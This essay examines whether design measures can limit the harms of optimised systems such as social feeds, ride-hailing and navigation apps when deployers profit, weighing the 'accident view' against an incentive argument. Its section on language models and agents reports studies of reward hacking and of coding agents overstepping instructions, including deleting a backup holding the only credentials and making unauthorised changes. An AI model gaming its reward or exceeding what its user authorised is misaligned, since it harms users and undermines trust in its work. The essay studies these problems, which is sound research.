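# Can better design limit the harms of optimised systems when their deployers profit from them?

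## Optimised systems, their deployers and those who bear the costs

An optimisation system is a deployed system that keeps adjusting its behaviour, using feedback from the world, to raise a measured quantity. Social media feeds, ride-hailing prices, navigation apps and some chatbots work this way. The deployer, the organisation that runs the system, chooses the quantity and takes the gains, while some of the costs fall on users or on people who never signed up for the service. Researchers have proposed many design changes to reduce those costs, but they disagree about how much such changes can achieve when the deployer profits from the harmful behaviour.

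*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a series of internal experiments that Facebook ran in 2020, called "P(Bad for the World)". The company had asked users whether certain posts were good or bad for the world, and found that they were more likely to judge a post bad if it had reached many people. A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down the news feed. Objectionable posts became less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often, and executives closely watched this measure, known as "sessions". The team's summary called the results good except for the drop in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in the feeds, but sessions and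 time spent did not fall, and the company approved this version.

Roose and colleagues gave no revenue figures, and a fall in sessions does not necessarily mean a fall in revenue. But Facebook sells advertising, and fewer visits give it fewer chances to show ads. A spokesman replied that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no decision-making power. The measure of harm was weak because it relied on users' opinions of posts, not on any injury that followed from them. Still, the team had found a ranking that did better by users' own judgments but worse on one of the company's main metrics, and it was up to the company to decide which to put first.

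### How an optimisation system works

*Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) sets out the standard parts of any optimisation problem. The variables, x, are what the system can change. The objective function, f(x), scores how good each choice is, and the constraints rule some choices out. The system searches the remaining choices for the one with the best value of f(x). In a feed, x is the selection and order of posts, and the objective is usually some measure of engagement, such as clicks, replies, time spent or return visits.

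X, the social network that used to be Twitter, publishes a description of its "For You" feed. In the version of May 2026, X (2026) lists fifteen actions that a user might take on seeing a post. Most of them are forms of engagement, such as liking, replying, sharing or lingering; a few are signs of dislike, such as muting the author or reporting the post. A model predicts the probability of each action, and the system adds the predictions up:

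score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Signs of dislike carry negative weights. After further adjustments, such as stopping one author from filling the feed, the system shows the user the highest-scoring posts.

PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that the documentation does not give the weights, which can change which post ranks first. In an invented example, a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A post that 10% of readers would like and 1% would answer scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A more provocative post, which 4% would like, 6% would answer and 0.2% would report, scores 0.04 + 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.54 and ranks higher. If the company cuts the weight of a reply from 10 to 2, the first post scores 0.12 and the second 0.06, so the order reverses even though the model's predictions are as accurate as before. Platforms change such weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute,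 a research centre at Columbia University.

Clicks and replies are proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for what someone wants. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain that ranking by engagement relies on revealed preferences, meaning that it treats engaging with a post as a sign that the user wanted to see it. Her stated preference, what she says she wants when asked, may differ. To compare the two, they had 806 Twitter users in February 2023 rate the top ten tweets from the engagement ranking and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed, shown in mixed order. The users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had picked. Yet randomised experiments at Twitter, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that the same kind of ranking made people spend more time on the platform.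 Engagement can therefore be a useful proxy for what the deployer values even when it is a poor one for what users value.

What turns a formula of this sort into an optimisation system is that its effects come back to it as data. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, write a single round as

θₜ* = arg max U(xₜ; θ)

where xₜ stands for the inputs at time t (a different use of the letter x), θ for the system's settings and U for the deployer's gain. The system finds the settings that make U largest for the current inputs. Those settings alter what people do, their behaviour supplies new inputs, and the system solves the problem again. Uber, the ride-hailing company, is their worked example. It takes in data from riders and drivers, from outside suppliers such as Google's maps, and from markets and regulators, and it uses them to match riders with drivers and to set both fares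 and drivers' pay. The effects reach well past the people in the car: Kulynych and colleagues point to studies that link Uber's activity to more congestion, more pollution and less public support for transit.

Deployers also learn by experiment. In an A/B test, a company splits its users at random, gives each group a different version and compares the results. Milli and colleagues note that platforms use such tests to find the ranking that best keeps users coming back. The people in the test bear the risk of a bad version, so *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) counts live experimentation among the ways such systems shift costs onto others.

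### Who bears the costs

Optimised systems involve or affect four parties. The developer builds the system, and the deployer runs it and chooses its objective. Facebook is both developer and deployer of its feed, whereas a shop that puts another firm's chatbot on its website is only a deployer. Users deal with the system directly; Uber's users include drivers as well as riders. Non-users are affected by the system without dealing with it, like people who live on a street where a navigation app sends traffic. Overdorf and colleagues observe that the navigation app Waze has no explicit way for such people to give input.

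Economists call costs of this kind externalities. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Pigou described cases in which person A, while providing a paid service to person B, incidentally does a disservice to others who cannot enforce compensation. One of his examples was factory smoke, which left a town to pay for extra washing, damaged buildings and artificial light. Another was motor cars that wore out the public roads. In such cases, the private return on an investment is higher than its return to society. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, describes the same gap in terms of cost. The private cost of production is lower than the social cost, which is the total that everyone bears, so the market produces too much of the good. If a change to a feed earns its deployer 10 and costs strangers 15, the deployer will want to make it, and society will be 5 worse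 off.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who have no part in the decision that causes it. Pigou saw that two parties cannot remove it by improving their contract, because the people affected are outside that contract. He proposed that the state intervene, particularly through taxes and subsidies.

In this strict sense, a feed's externalities are its effects on people who do not use it. These are harder to observe than smoke, but Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) have tried to measure them for TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. The standard way to value a product takes everyone else's use of it as given. By that measure, the college students in their experiments, who had real incentives to answer truthfully, gained from both platforms. When the calculation included the harm to people who are not on a platform, the effect on welfare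 was negative. Some active users would have preferred the platform not to exist. Pigou had allowed for a similar effect under a wider definition of social product, giving the example of a motorist who stops enjoying his car because other people can now buy a better one.

Harm to users is different because they have agreed to use the service, although they may misjudge whether it is good for them. Allcott (2019) reported a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Deactivation made them less informed about the news and less politically polarised, and it raised their subjective well-being. Afterwards they used Facebook much less and valued it less. If people value a service less after a month without it, their earlier willingness to use it is weak evidence that it was good for them. But Facebook also had benefits,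 since people knew less about the news without it.

Much of the debate calls both kinds of harm externalities. Kulynych and colleagues do so explicitly, and their formal definition shows how the two run together. They imagine a well-meaning deployer that weighs its own gain, U(θ), against its estimate of the benefit to society, B̂(θ). The true benefit is B(θ). Let θ* be the settings it chooses and θ° the settings it would have chosen had it known B. The externality is then

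ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)

and a negative ΔB means that society is worse off than it needed to be. The deployer's estimate may be wrong because it left out the neighbours, or because it misread its own users, and ΔB will register either mistake. There is some sense in this broad usage where a service is free, since the party that pays Facebook is the advertiser, and a user's position is then not so far from that of Pigou's bystander.

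The difference between users and non-users still matters for remedies. Users who discover the harm can leave, and losing them gives the deployer a reason to act. Non-users can't apply that pressure because they have no custom to withdraw. If Bursztyn and colleagues are right, even users have less power than they seem to, because anyone who leaves alone becomes a non-user and is harmed by other people's continued use.

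### Design measures and the ways they fail

A design measure is a change to a system's objective, constraints, data or interface that is meant to reduce harm. The most thorough kind replaces the objective, for instance by ranking posts according to what users say they value instead of what they click on. A milder kind keeps the objective and adds a penalty. In the notation of Nokhiz and colleagues, a system that was minimising a cost f(x) would instead minimise

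f(x) + γE⁻(x) − δE⁺(x)

where E⁻ and E⁺ are the harms and benefits to outsiders, and γ and δ say how heavily each of them counts. Everything then depends on γ. With γ close to zero the penalty exists on paper and changes almost nothing. Facebook's two experiments can be read in these terms: the approved version spread the penalty over more posts and made it lighter on each.

No amount of engagement can override a hard constraint, such as the filter X uses to remove spam and gore after scoring. A negative weight on reports is only a penalty, which a post can outweigh by drawing enough replies. A deployer can also collect better data, as Facebook did with a survey that gave its engineers information about users' judgements that clicks did not contain. Finally, a deployer can leave the ranking alone and change the interface. Twitter let users switch to a chronological feed, and Facebook staff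 proposed a feature, "correct the record", that would tell people when they had interacted with false news and direct them to a fact-check.

Critics say that measures like these cannot mitigate the harms of optimisation. They may mean that the harms persist even when a willing deployer applies the measures, that the measures work but deployers do not adopt them, or that deployers adopt them and later weaken them.

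Niantic seems to have tried a fix that did not work. Its game Pokémon Go placed fewer creatures in rural areas and majority-black neighbourhoods because of imbalances in its map data. Overdorf and colleagues report that the company tried to correct this by reprocessing the data and had great difficulty. Facebook's stronger demotion of bad posts worked, but the company did not adopt it. It is harder to establish that a company adopted a measure and then retreated from it. After the election of November 2020, Facebook gave more weight to its internal scores for the quality of news publishers, which made mainstream outlets more visible and hyperpartisan pages less so. Some employees asked to keep the change. Guy Rosen, an executive, said the company had never planned to make it permanent, so by his account ending it would not be a retreat.

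It can be just as hard to tell whether a measure failed or the deployer refused it. Two people with knowledge of the discussions told Roose and colleagues that policy executives had vetoed "correct the record" because they feared its notices would go disproportionately to people who shared false news from right-wing sites. That motive would be more political than commercial. Rosen, however, said the tool had not been as effective as the company hoped. Outsiders without the test results have little way of knowing which account is right.

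The accident view, which Overdorf and colleagues find among AI safety experts, is that the harms of optimisation are unintended results of poor design, such as a wrong objective or bad data, and that better design can correct them. The incentive argument, which Overdorf and colleagues set against it, is that design measures fail where the deployer gains from the harmful objective, because the deployer decides whether to adopt them. If so, change must come from law, institutions or the people affected.

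## The accident view: harm as a design error

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is the source of much of the accident view's vocabulary. It defines an accident as unintended, harmful behaviour that can result from flaws in the design of a real-world AI system. Someone builds a system for a task, and it produces harmful results that they did not expect.

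This definition does not cover harm that a deployer foresees and accepts, and Amodei and colleagues did not claim that every harm is an accident. They wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but set those subjects aside to discuss accidents. The accident view goes further and applies to the harms of optimisation in general.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

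Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong. Their running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, in which case even perfect learning from unlimited data would end in harm. An objective that rewards the task and ignores everything else can cause negative side effects. For example, a robot rewarded only for cleaning will knock over a vase if that lets it clean faster. An objective that the system can satisfy without doing the job leads to reward hacking. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its vision, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more of them.

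In other cases the designer knows what to reward but can't check it often enough, a problem known as scalable oversight. The best judge of the robot's work might be someone who spent hours inspecting the office, but nobody can do that after every training attempt. The robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt, and these don't distinguish a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone.

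Even with the right objective, the learning can go wrong. The robot learns partly by trying things out, and some experiments, like putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, are too dangerous. Amodei and colleagues call this the problem of safe exploration. The robot may also face distributional shift, meaning conditions unlike those it trained in, and use harsh factory cleaning products in an office.

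Even careful designers can make errors like these. A designer might notice that the robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach. The robot can then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues argue that wrong objectives have general causes, so researchers should look for general remedies instead of blaming each designer. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an objective to a contract that cannot cover every situation. People fill the gaps with a shared sense of what counts as wrongful, which a robot lacks. The paper treats the problem as fundamental and "not merely the result of poor engineering".

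Some evidence suggests that accidents, in a loose sense, are common. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in eight. If the database is representative, they wrote, most incidents happen by accident. But a company can keep a harmful ranking for profit without being malicious, so their count can't be used to separate design errors from profitable harms.

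### Penalties for side effects

Side effects are the closest of the five problems to externalities. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but it could also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for penalties that would work without such a list.

The simplest is a penalty on any change to the surroundings. Let R(sᵢ) be the reward for the task when the world is in state sᵢ, s₀ the state in which the robot started, d the distance between the two states and λ the weight of the penalty. The robot then maximises

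R(sᵢ) − λ × d(sᵢ, s₀)

In an invented example, a robot has to carry a box across a room. The short route earns 15 points but breaks a vase, while the long route earns 13 and spares it. The robot loses λ points for each unit of change it causes. Moving the box counts as one unit and breaking the vase as another, so the short route scores 15 − 2λ and the long route 13 − λ. The robot takes the long route if λ is above 2, but if λ is above 13, it does best by standing still, which scores 0.

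Even with a well-chosen weight, this robot would resist changes it did not cause. If someone moved a chair, the robot could raise its score by moving it back. A better baseline is the state the world would have reached if the robot had done nothing, which excludes changes that would have happened anyway. But doing nothing is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Designers could instead start from a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that they know is safe but not very effective, and improve it from there. All these versions depend on how the designer measures distance. For example, a spinning fan may count as a constant part of the room or as a constant source of change.

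The system could also learn the penalty for side effects by training on many tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over furniture. If designers train the part that avoids side effects separately from the part that does the task, they can reuse the first part in a new robot. This depends on side effects being similar across tasks, so it would help less with kinds of damage that never came up in training.

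A penalty on influence would keep the robot out of positions in which it could easily do damage. For example, it should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. Influence can be measured by empowerment, the maximum information that the robot's possible actions could carry about the future state of its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues show that penalising empowerment would not quite work. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the robot can either press it or not. If someone nearby writes down everything the robot does, its empowerment is at the maximum, though its effect on the world may be small. The penalty could even lead the robot to smash the vase now, because it could then no longer break it later.

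Designers can also keep the system uncertain about its reward. People have usually arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them, so a random change is more likely to be bad than good. A system that started from this assumption would have a reason to avoid large effects. It would still need a baseline for measuring changes, so it shares part of the distance penalty's problem.

Amodei and colleagues point out that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities. A side effect that everyone likes need not be avoided, but a distance penalty would still count it. To do better, the system would have to model the interests of the people it affects. One approach is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system and a person work together towards the person's goals. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought practical systems were still a long way from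 doing this well enough to avoid side effects in general. Learning one person's goals also does not show the system what other people affected by it want.

### Objectives that leave out what people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, identified when an incomplete objective is bound to do harm. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can write only J of them into the objective (J < L). The person's utility, U, rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The system optimises until the objective can go no higher.

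Their example is a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, the designer includes only revenue and quality in the objective. The table uses invented values within this limit to show what could happen, and adds the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

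| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does some good, because revenue and quality start low and losing a little diversity hardly matters. After that, utility falls while the objective keeps rising, so a designer who watched only the objective would see steady improvement.

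Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. That value may be tolerable, but their main theorem gives conditions under which the outcome is disastrous. It applies if pushing the world too far in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen when each attribute has diminishing returns. Utility will then end up below any chosen level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every optimisation algorithm. The result concerns the long run, though, and a system that stopped at the "early" stage in the table would have left everyone better off.

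One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but the system must avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things, which was also the problem with the distance penalty.

The other remedy is to review the objective regularly. At set intervals the person checks the state of the world and keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the system off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the system could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute in return for a tiny gain, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the objective. Under that assumption, the new objective should consist of the attributes that currently yield the most utility for a given amount of resources. At the "late" stage in the table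 these are diversity and well-being, which yield seven times as much as revenue and quality. Utility is then certain to rise for a while, as long as the system does not change the world faster than the person can respond. If the system can also hold everything else constant, repeated updates lead to the best attainable state.

### How well technical fixes work in language models and agents

When Amodei and colleagues wrote about these remedies, most were ideas for experiments in toy environments. Researchers have since tried many of them on language models. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The language model can learn to raise its predicted score without giving better answers.

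The 2016 paper observed that an ordinary reward function is static and cannot respond to attempts to game it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes one that can. At intervals during training, a language model examines sample outputs and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. Another model applies the penalties to every answer. In tests on clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score but eventually worsened results on outside benchmarks. With the evolving penalties, training could continue longer and produced better results.

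Other methods leave the reward unchanged or split it into parts. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts training updates to directions typical of runs without hacking. On mathematical reasoning, this preserved more of the model's ability and delayed the use of shortcuts, but did not eliminate it. *IR³* (2026) proposes splitting a learned reward into a clean part and a part that encourages hacking. In one version, the designer sets a ceiling on hacking and the penalty grows automatically whenever the model exceeds it, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right λ. However, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), each component that designers add to a reward gives the model something new to exploit.

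Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, had less success. They adapted small grid puzzles in which the agent sees one reward while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. In one puzzle, the agent should complete laps of a track, and it earns reward for stepping on arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini, without any training on the puzzle, ended up stepping back and forth between two cells. The prompts did not state the goal, so ambiguity might explain some of these failures. When they told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, but the maximum was about 45.

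They then trained smaller models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. This widened the gap between the two scores, because the models settled into a rewarding routine before they found the safe one. Different prompts, more exploration and more precise credit for individual actions did not solve the problem. These were toy tasks and small models, and the fixes changed how the models searched without changing what earned reward. The result is therefore compatible with the progress Baldo and colleagues made by changing the reward.

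Coding agents now give researchers something close to a real cleaning robot for studying side effects. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to tidy a folder that held two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four products they tried deleted the backup. Across 500 scenarios, how often agents went beyond their instructions depended more on the software around the model than on the choice of model. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, against 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands and 27.7% inside Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, though Qu and colleagues excluded its runs that timed out.

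Asking first had a larger downside in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested eleven models on email, calendar and ticket tasks. The benchmark avoids the puzzle of the spinning fan by specifying which changes the user has authorised and counting any other change as damage, whatever its size. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When a request was ambiguous, such as when two emails had the same subject, they acted without asking 38.8% of the time, despite instructions to ask. A stricter policy of confirming before acting cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in the three models tested with it, but task completion fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Training does not necessarily teach models to ask either. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained models learned to ask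 which contact the user meant.

These benchmarks measure whether an agent stays within what its user allowed. If the user authorises an email, sending it counts as harmless even if it harms the recipient. An agent could therefore get a perfect score and still harm people other than its user.

### A deployer who wants the fix

Someone has to apply all these remedies. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular still. They say developers can catch an obviously broken loop like this in testing, or replace it when the results are bad, and lose revenue only temporarily. Here the error costs the deployer money, so the deployer has a good reason to look for it.

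A penalty for side effects can instead conflict with the deployer's interests. The deployer has to choose λ, and a higher λ can mean less of what the deployer wanted from the system. The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also depends on what the deployer values. The utility in their theorem belongs to the "principal", who may be a user, a designer or a company, and in their example the designer cares about the community's well-being. If a company cared only about revenue and engagement quality, its objective would include everything it valued. The last row of the table would be its best outcome, and it would have no reason to change the objective or switch the system off.

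In practice, the remedies depend on a deployer who wants to stop the harm and lacks only the means. This is plausible for a coding agent that deletes backups, since its maker gains nothing from the deletion and may lose the customer. But the maker has less reason to fix the problem if the customer doesn't notice it. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for runs in which an agent finishes the task but does damage along the way, and warns that the finished task may reassure users. The assumption that the deployer wants to stop the harm is harder to defend for a navigation app that sends traffic down residential streets, because the residents may not be its customers. Overdorf and colleagues dispute this assumption.

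## The incentive argument: why a deployer may refuse a fix

Overdorf and colleagues addressed their 2018 paper to researchers in algorithmic fairness, who try to stop algorithms from disadvantaging groups such as women or ethnic minorities. They argue that this field often shares the accident view. They say a company may lack the incentive to correct a harm, or may have the incentive but lack the knowledge or the means. They call better design methods "absolutely necessary" but insufficient on their own.

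### Unwilling deployers and uninformed ones

Companies run ride-hailing, navigation, lending and advertising systems to maximise their return on investment, and this goal can easily conflict with fairness. When it does, the company may have chosen the harmful objective on purpose. Overdorf and colleagues say that people dismiss this possibility when they describe the harm as an accident.

A company can choose a harmful objective without wanting the harm. A navigation company wants short journeys and gains nothing from noise in a residential street, so it would lose nothing by using an equally fast route that avoided the street. By contrast, Overdorf and colleagues say, without giving a source, that Uber matches riders with drivers so as to maximise its profit while minimising drivers' wages. If that is right, then at a given fare each dollar the drivers lose is a dollar the company keeps,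 and no better design can return it to them without reducing the company's profit.

A company may also call a profitable choice an accident. Overdorf and colleagues cite a class action lawsuit which claimed that Facebook had inflated its figures for the time users spent viewing videos by as much as 900% to increase its advertising revenue. They worry that a company in this position could escape responsibility by blaming machine learning. The allegation doesn't prove that Facebook did this. But the plaintiffs were paying customers who were able to sue, whereas someone whose street fills with cars because of a navigation app has no contract with the company.

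Deployers who want to reduce harm may not know what to change. They collect the data that are easy to capture, which can leave out much of what matters to the people affected. Fairness methods usually examine an algorithm's inputs and outputs, but many harms appear only once the system is in use. For example, police who follow a crime-prediction system will record more crime in the districts where it sends them, and those records can then make the system send them back. Congestion on a side street may depend on several routing apps, so a company could test its own product thoroughly and still miss the problem.

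Kulynych and colleagues make a similar point about Pokémon Go. Even if Niantic had spread its creatures evenly between cities and the countryside, people who live or work beside a popular spot would still have had crowds of players outside. A measure of fairness between players would not have counted these neighbours.

The incentive argument is consistent with some harms being accidents. Overdorf and colleagues' list of common externalities includes distributional shift and reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues had classed as accidents. But it also includes two that a company would have little reason to regret: favouring "high-value" users, and mass data collection, which concentrates resources and power in a few companies.

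### What a fairness constraint leaves alone

A fairness constraint requires a system to treat groups equally in some specified sense. Overdorf and colleagues object that a system can meet such a requirement while pursuing a harmful goal. Uber could ensure that drivers from every group earn similar wages and are equally likely to find riders, but this would not raise wages that the company had suppressed.

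In an invented example, two equally large groups of drivers earn $14 and $12 an hour, and both would earn $18 if the company did not hold their pay down. The company can satisfy an equal-pay constraint by paying everyone $13. This costs it nothing, and the average driver is still $5 short. The company might welcome the constraint, because it can then describe its pay as fair.

Their other example is a credit-scoring system tuned to distribute subprime loans fairly. These are expensive loans for people with poor credit. If the loans hurt borrowers, the fairness constraint only distributes that harm fairly across groups.

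Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) took this to an extreme in their satire *A Mulching Proposal*. Their imaginary system selects elderly people and turns them into nutritious slurry. They set out to make it fair, accountable and transparent, meaning free of discriminatory bias, answerable to the people subject to it, and open about how and why it makes its decisions. The system could meet all these conditions and still turn people into slurry. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) presents a model that can follow any society's views about whom to mulch. It updates the satire for pluralistic alignment, which is research on making language models reflect the values of many different people.

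Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, give a mathematical version of the objection. An employer decides whether to hire each applicant (W = 1) or not (W = 0). M is the applicant's productivity and c is the wage. The employer maximises the average of

W × (M − c)

which is its profit per applicant. A popular definition of fairness, predictive parity, requires the people hired from each group to be equally productive on average. Suppose that M, like W, is either 0 or 1, and that the employer can predict it perfectly. Kasy and Abebe point out that an employer who simply maximises profit then satisfies predictive parity automatically.

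Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs. Sixty in the first group would have a productivity of 1, but only 20 in the second would, because its members went to worse schools. Everyone else would have a productivity of 0. If the wage is between 0 and 1, an employer that maximises profit and predicts productivity perfectly hires exactly those 80 people. Average productivity among those hired is 1 in both groups, so the hiring counts as fair, though the first group gets three times as many jobs. By this standard, an employer is unfair only if it departs from profit maximisation or predicts productivity badly. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, says that most definitions of algorithmic fairness encode the interests of decision-makers in this way.

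This result depends on perfect prediction, which no employer has. When predictions are imperfect, requiring predictive parity can reduce the employer's profit. Kasy and Abebe also acknowledge that some definitions of fairness, such as disparate impact, do not refer to merit. A test that compared hiring rates would detect the gap between 60 and 20. However, they cite earlier research in which stricter fairness criteria could leave both groups worse off.

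*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) answers part of the objection. It models the people subject to a decision as having their own utility, which can reflect that the same decision hurts someone with few resources more than someone with many. A regulator then judges the system by how it distributes this utility. Such a model could account for low wages or a damaging loan, but not for harm to people who live beside a busy Pokémon Go spot, since the system makes no decisions about them.

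### Four premises and the objections to them

Overdorf and colleagues did not set out the incentive argument in numbered steps, but it needs four premises:

1. The system raises what the deployer values.
2. Part of the harm falls on other people.
3. Reducing that harm costs the deployer something.
4. The deployer decides whether to reduce it.

If the deployer also acts only for its own gain, it will refuse the design measure. This assumption is strong, because managers can have scruples and employees can press for changes, as some did at Facebook. Overdorf and colleagues claim only that deployers "may lack incentives", which is easier to defend.

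Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, and whether each is true can vary between systems. Premise 4 is partly a matter of definition, because a deployer is the organisation that chooses the objective. But how freely it can choose is an empirical matter, and the law can change that.

**Premise 1 is that the system raises what the deployer values.** Reward hacking is the best reason to doubt this. If a feed earns clicks with misleading headlines but drives readers away within a year, the feed has raised its measure without giving the deployer what it wanted, so the deployer has its own reason to correct the error. But the incentive argument can hold even if the system is imperfect. A feed that raises revenue somewhat inefficiently is still worth running, and a better proxy for revenue could leave the harm to other people unchanged or increase it.

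**The second premise is that part of the harm falls on people other than the deployer.** The deployer may bear some of it through lost business, but only if customers notice the harm and can go elsewhere. The premise is most likely to hold when the harm falls on non-users, who have no business to withdraw.

**The third premise is that reducing the harm costs the deployer something.** The objection is that this cost may be tiny. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a bank deciding on loans. The rule that was best for the bank left women worse off than men, but the bank could have made its lending much fairer by giving up very little utility.

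Sometimes a measure may even pay for itself. *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI* (Slee, 2019) describes how Airbnb expelled about a thousand hosts in New York when the gap between its listings and its stated aims threatened to bring restrictions on its business. YouTube acted against disturbing children's videos after an essay about them spread widely. Technical standards can also benefit large companies, because smaller rivals can't afford the expertise to meet them.

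Slee is still pessimistic. He argues that platforms have an incentive to take ownership of a problem "but not to fix it", because doing so helps them ward off regulation. A company with that incentive will prefer measures that impress outsiders, even if other measures would reduce harm more.

**Premise 4** is that the deployer decides whether to adopt a fix, but a regulator can take much of that decision away. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) complain that research on algorithmic bias usually assumes that the designer shares society's preferences. In their model, some employers prefer not to hire from a disadvantaged group, and the regulator does not know which ones.

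When people make hiring decisions, every extra detail that a regulator lets employers use from an applicant's CV improves their predictions, but also gives prejudiced employers another way to screen people out. Some discrimination always remains. If employers use algorithms and must disclose the data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can see which details predict productivity. It can then force prejudiced employers to make the same decisions as unprejudiced ones, which eliminates discrimination.

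This shows that a deployer's refusal need not be final. But the regulator in the model wants exactly what an unprejudiced employer wants, so it can use unprejudiced employers as the standard for prejudiced ones. If a harm is profitable, companies without any prejudice will cause it too, and the regulator will need another standard. Disclosure also has to be compulsory, and Rambachan and colleagues assume that it covers everything.

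The people affected can also limit the deployer's freedom. They can use protective optimisation technologies to change a system's inputs or surroundings without asking its deployer.

### A model of a willing deployer

Kulynych and colleagues put part of this argument into mathematics when they revised their paper in 2020. The deployer chooses the settings θ to raise both its own gain, U, and its estimate of the benefit to society, B̂:

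max {U(θ), B̂(θ)}

Usually no settings are best for both quantities. Settings are Pareto-optimal if the deployer cannot improve either quantity without reducing the other, and together these settings form the Pareto frontier. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies a similar frontier, between a decision-maker's utility and fairness to groups. The true benefit to society, B, is broader than group fairness because it can include effects on people who never use the system.

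At each point on the frontier, there is a number λ between 0 and 1 for which

λ∇U(θ) + (1 − λ)∇B̂(θ) = 0

∇ stands for the gradient, which shows how steeply a quantity rises and in what direction. The equation means that the pulls of profit and estimated social benefit cancel out. The larger λ is, the more weight the deployer gives to its own gain.

Kulynych and colleagues assume a deployer with good intentions. It picks the point on the whole frontier that it believes is best for society. It might have chosen differently if it had known B, and the resulting shortfall, ΔB, comes entirely from its estimate of B.

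In an invented example, a navigation company sends a share s of its traffic down a side street, and its own gain is highest at s = 1. Its estimate of the social benefit counts only the drivers:

B̂(s) = 4s − 4s²

This is highest at s = ½. The frontier therefore runs from ½ to 1, because below ½ the company could increase both its own gain and the estimated benefit by raising s. With the best intentions, it picks ½. But residents of the street lose 2s, so the true benefit is

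B(s) = 2s − 4s²

which is highest at s = ¼. There B is 0.25, while at ½ it is 0. So ΔB is −0.25, and the whole shortfall comes from leaving out the residents.

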